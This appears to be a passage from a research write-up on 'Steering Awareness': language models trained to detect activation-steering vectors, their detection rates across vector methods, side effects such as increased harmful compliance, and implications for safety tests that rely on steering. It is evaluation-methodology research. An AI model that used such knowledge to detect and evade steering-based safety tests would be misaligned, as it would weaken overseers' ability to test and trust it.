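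Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected 94% of random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors, so the trained models weren't reacting only to a large disturbance. But it failed to detect many steering vectors built in other ways. Detection rates were 64% to 96% for methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training vectors, and at most 9% for those with a cosine similarity below 0.3. A model trained to detect difference-in-means vectors can therefore miss almost all vectors from principal component analysis.

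Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. Training also made Qwen 2.5 32B comply with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%, and reduced Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling Gemma's adapter down to 70% brought its accuracy back up to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%.

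There may be a tension between avoiding side effects and avoiding detection. *Steering Awareness* models the ease of detecting a vector v at strength α as

α√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how activations normally vary. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, a vector stands out most in directions where activations normally vary little. COAST treats roughly those same directions as the cheapest ones to change. Its less damaging edits could therefore be easier for a model to detect, although this is a prediction from the two formulas and not a measured result.

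The immediate concern that models will detect steering during safety tests is limited, because models that hadn't been trained to detect it rarely did. *Steering Awareness* also cites Lindsey (2025), who found that production Claude models detected injected vectors only unreliably. But a model can respond to steering without reporting it, and other research cited in the paper found internal signs of detection in open models, which the final layers suppressed. A test that relies on steering should therefore measure how often the model detects the vector and how often it gives false alarms on unsteered runs. Important results should also hold with vectors built by a different method and pointing in a clearly different direction, since a detector tuned to one kind may miss the other.
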